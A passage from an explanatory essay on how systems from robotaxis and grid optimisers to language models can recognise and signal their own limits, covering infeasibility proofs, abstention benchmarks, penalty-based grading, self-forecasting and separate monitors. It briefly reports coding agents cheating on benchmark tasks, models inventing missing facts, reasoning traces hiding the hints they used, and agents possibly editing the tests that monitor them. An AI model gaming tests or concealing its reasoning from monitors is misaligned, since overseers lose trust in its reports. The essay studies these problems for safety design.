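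Changes aimed at dark traffic lights won't help with every problem that affects many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that account for fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them. An exercise could include a failure that the company hasn't prepared for, such as an earthquake that blocks roads and cuts the mobile network while the traffic lights keep working.

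## What a system can know about its own limits

Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at many dark traffic lights that they could probably have handled alone. If the cars could have reliably estimated which junctions they could handle, they would have sent fewer requests and left the remote staff free for the hard ones. How much people can trust such an estimate depends on what the system bases it on. Occasionally a program can prove that a task has no solution. More often it can only predict, from experience with similar cases, that it will probably fail. Sometimes it can detect only that the situation is unfamiliar.

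### Proving that no solution exists

Suppose two lines supply a town, and x and y are the power on each line in hundreds of megawatts. The first line can carry at most 4, the second at most 5, and the town needs at least 10:

x ≤ 4, y ≤ 5, x + y ≥ 10.

Adding the first two limits gives x + y ≤ 9, which contradicts the third, so no plan can satisfy all three, however long the program searches. The operator can check this with one addition, so she doesn't have to trust the program.

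Any two of these constraints can hold together. For example, x = 5 and y = 5 would supply the town within the second line's limit. Mathematicians call such a set an irreducible infeasible subsystem, meaning that its constraints can't all hold, but could if any one were dropped. Here the operator can raise the first line's limit to 5, raise the second's to 6, or cut the town's consumption to 9. She can ignore the thousands of other limits on the grid, which play no part in the conflict. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes optimisation software, adds that the cause may also be a mistake in the input data. An operator who sees "x ≤ 4" in a set of three may notice at once that someone typed 4 instead of 40.

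One way to find a conflicting set of constraints is the deletion filter, which *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) lists among the standard methods. The program removes one constraint at a time, tests whether the rest still conflict, and puts the constraint back only if the conflict disappears. Suppose an agreement with a neighbouring operator also requires at least 5 on the first line.

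| Constraint removed | Can the remaining ones hold? | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x ≤ 4 | Yes, with x = 5 and y = 5 | Puts it back |
| y ≤ 5 | No | Leaves it out |
| x + y ≥ 10 | No | Leaves it out |
| x ≥ 5 | Yes | Puts it back |

The program correctly reports that x ≤ 4 conflicts with x ≥ 5, but this is only one of two conflicts. If the operator persuades her neighbour to accept 4, the town will still be short of power. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains that making a problem solvable requires removing or relaxing at least one constraint from every conflicting set. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Here x ≤ 4 belongs to both sets, so raising the first line's limit to 5 resolves both conflicts.

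*Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) uses the term "minimal correction set" for a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, with none removed unnecessarily. An operator with ten minutes left would probably prefer a short list of these sets, because removing any one of them is enough to resolve the conflict.

A search that runs out of time doesn't prove that no plan works, because that would require ruling out every possible plan. The agents in the grid competition could choose from about 70,000 switching actions, which allows roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sequences of four. A program that tests 1,000 random sequences a second for ten minutes will have tried 600,000. If all of them fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 sequence in 200,000 works, so as many as 120 trillion could still work. Real programs try promising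 actions first, so their failures are stronger evidence that no plan works, but nobody can calculate how much stronger.

Proofs are also harder for problems like switching, because opening or closing a line is a yes-or-no decision and a proof may have to work through a huge number of combinations. When all the constraints are simple sums, as in the town's case, an impossible set always has a short proof by addition. SCIP offers a faster option that returns a conflicting set without guaranteeing that every constraint in it is needed. The set is still enough to prove that the problem has no solution, but the operator might waste time on limits that don't matter.

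Even a perfect proof applies only to the model it is based on. In 2003 MISO's model of the power grid still showed a line in service after it had tripped, so a proof based on that model would not have applied to the actual grid. A coding agent usually has no such model. The contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench* cannot all pass, but the agent has to notice this by reading them.

### Declining questions that have no answer

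Language models are the hardest systems to judge on this, because they can answer almost anything fluently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively, mixed with ordinary ones. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. An abstention could be "I don't know", a request for the dog's weight or a partial answer that points out what is missing.

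Models were nearly perfect at abstaining on one collection of unknowable questions, but they almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama 3.1 abstaining about as often at 405 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It improves results in mathematics and science, but the two reasoning models the researchers tested abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics problems with missing information. In one case the model invented the missing fact and then used it to solve the problem correctly. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstentions stayed level on one set of problems and fell on another.

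The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't report this. That is more promising for an alarm than if the models lacked the information. If the information is already in the model, designers need a way to extract it.

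Models abstained more often when an instruction listed the situations in which to do so, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this cures the underlying problem. Their figures need some caution because another language model decided which answers counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human judgements in 88% of a sample. The newest models in the test also date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times.

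### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests encourage language models to guess rather than admit doubt. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, and developers who choose models by their test scores will tend to choose those that guess. The paper reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the source of many of the coding tasks that agents cheated on.

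Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to say so in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty for an error should be

t / (1 − t).

For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model that is right with probability p then scores

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

on average, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The table gives the average score for answering under four penalties. "I don't know" always scores 0.

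| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

This is the deferral rule in another form. "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a correct answer and an error scores 4 points less, so h/L is 1/4. If the operator never makes mistakes, the rule again gives a threshold of 0.75.

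*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested the effect on four models with 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, but when the question stated a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at the first result would have discarded a method that made the model more reliable.

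The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering. Better grading encourages a model to abstain when in doubt, but the model also needs an accurate estimate of p.

Some independent evidence supports the argument about incentives. Kirichenko and colleagues examined versions of one open model saved at successive stages of training. Abstention generally improved in the first two stages, then fell in the last, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Evidence from one model family can't establish the cause, but the fall came at the stage where the argument predicts it.

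### Forecasting success before and during a task

An operator would like to know before a task starts whether the system is likely to finish it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

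An overconfident model can still support a useful alarm, because a designer can set the threshold from past cases, as with KnowNo. If a model forecasts a 95% chance of success on every task it solves and 85% on every task it fails, an alarm for anything below 90% would catch every failure. If it forecasts 90% for every task, no threshold can separate the failures from the successes.

In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would average 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth offer was accepting about half the time. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and made almost no profit.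 All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, but those forecasts were inaccurate.

The third experiment most closely resembles a working alarm. Models worked on 499 real software problems with up to 70 tool calls each, and the researchers asked for a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and the two groups were easiest to tell apart early on. For these models, an alarm that used only the latest forecast would have become less reliable as the work went on. Most of the OpenAI models separated the two groups better over time, so a designer has to test each model individually.

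Reasoning models did no better than others in this experiment. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may forecast better. On the single-step tasks, newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill at a type of task was a comparatively poor predictor of how well it did. The model's confidence in individual cases was badly calibrated, but in many tasks it still helped to decide when to abstain. An operator should therefore ask a model how confident it is in the case at hand, rather than how good it is at that type of task.

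### Reports of internal states

When a model predicts that it will fail, it might be using information about its own processing, which researchers call "introspection", or it might be recognising a hard question, as an outside observer could. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model was not introspecting when it described how it had written a poem. They say a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, did meet a minimal definition of introspection that doesn't require conscious experience.

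A more direct test is to change a model's internal activity and see whether the model detects the change. Lindsey added a pattern that represents a concept to the internal signals of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models sometimes detected it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this ability as real but unreliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that it is too strong to conclude that models can track such changes. It also criticises studies in which models predict labels derived from their own internal signals, because a model might be able to work out the same labels from the input alone.

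Researchers also disagree about whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues found that it does when both are trained to make the prediction. Other researchers replied that models predict similar models best, and every model is most similar to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found hardly any advantage. Models' descriptions of their own tendencies predicted their behaviour with a score of +0.24, while the averaged self-descriptions of other models scored +0.35. Averaging several answers removes some noise, which may explain part of that gap. But answers to a question about capable AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour as well as answers to a question about the model itself. Newer and larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at describing what was particular to them.

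An alarm can be useful even if the model isn't truly introspecting. If the model sees that a task looks hard and correctly predicts that it will fail, the operator gets the same warning that introspection would give her. Introspection matters for failures that the task gives no sign of, such as a fault in one particular model, and self-reports are a weak safeguard against those.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

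Out-of-distribution detection means trying to recognise inputs unlike those a system was trained on, as some of the robot monitors did with camera images. It is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence because it doesn't predict whether the system will succeed. For example, a robot may handle an unfamiliar green towel well, while a language model may give the wrong birthday for an obscure person even though the question resembles thousands of others in its training data.

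Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also hard in principle, because the training data contain only familiar examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if some training method approaches the best achievable error as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar conditions under consideration. They proved that no method can do this if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap without restriction.

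For example, a detector might learn from a line whose load was always between 40% and 60% in normal operation. In one possible future, unfamiliar conditions always produce loads above 90%. In another, they are common and always produce loads between 55% and 60%. The best detector for the first future stays silent at 57%, while the best detector for the second may have to raise an alarm there. But the training data are the same in both cases, so any given method produces the same detector for both. More data from normal operation wouldn't help, because the two futures differ only in their unfamiliar conditions.

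Even without any overlap, an unfamiliar reading might be a rare normal one or something new. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that, for a common type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector could then eventually see every normal input. Digital sensors have a finite number of possible readings, but a camera can produce more images than any data set will ever cover. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, though some remain.

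These theorems rule out a detector that works for everything, but useful ones are still possible. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable in some practical settings, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They recommend different methods for different situations. A designer should therefore list the changes that a detector has to catch, such as fog, a moved camera or a broken sensor, and test it on each, instead of making the untested claim that it detects "anything unusual".

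### Does an alarm require self-awareness?

The call for "meta-awareness" in the paper on grid assistants suggests a tempting argument that a system needs some awareness of itself, because it must signal its failures and can't signal a failure it doesn't know about.

The second step is doubtful because a separate monitor can raise the alarm. The watchdog that FirstEnergy lacked in 2003 would only have had to count the minutes since the alarm program's last heartbeat signal, so the program would not have had to detect that it had stalled. A monitor that checks a robot's assumptions about closed corridors works the same way.

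A defender of the argument could count the monitor as part of the system and say that the whole system knows about its failure. This preserves the second step but makes the conclusion much weaker. It now requires only that some component has information about the failure and can pass it on in time. Even a warning from inside the main program needn't involve self-awareness. For example, the proof that x + y can't reach 10 describes two lines and a town, not the program that found it.

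A better argument for building the alarm into the system itself is that an outside monitor has less information. A monitor that reads only a language model's final answers will miss doubts expressed in the model's reasoning. Designers can reduce this disadvantage by giving the monitor more access, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they passed the reasoning to the model that judged abstentions. The judge then found more expressions of doubt, but it also more often counted definite answers as abstentions, particularly for a model trained to interrupt itself with "Wait". Written reasoning can also omit what influenced the answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

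A monitor inside the system has a different weakness, since it may share the errors it is supposed to catch. An agent that has misunderstood a bug report will probably judge its solution by the same misunderstanding. Flight 447's computers compared readings from three airspeed probes, but ice could block all three at once.

A separate monitor can catch failures that a system's self-assessment misses, even if the monitor has less information. Suppose a hypothetical coding agent fails 100 times, 50 times through a slip and 50 times because it misunderstood the task. Its self-assessment catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, for a total of 50 failures. A separate monitor with less information catches half of each kind, also 50 in total. If the two work independently within each kind, together they miss an average of 2.5 slips and 22.5 misunderstandings, and so catch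 75 failures. A second copy of the self-assessment that makes the same errors would catch no additional failures. Adding the separate monitor also causes more false alarms. If each check independently interrupts 5% of the tasks the agent is doing correctly, together they interrupt almost 10%.

If models do predict similar models best, an outside monitor similar to the agent would forecast its behaviour well but would also be likely to misread the same bug report. A very different model would share fewer of the agent's errors but understand less of what it was doing. For a coding agent, the project's tests and a record of its commands can serve as a monitor that doesn't share the agent's interpretation of the task, provided the agent can't edit them.
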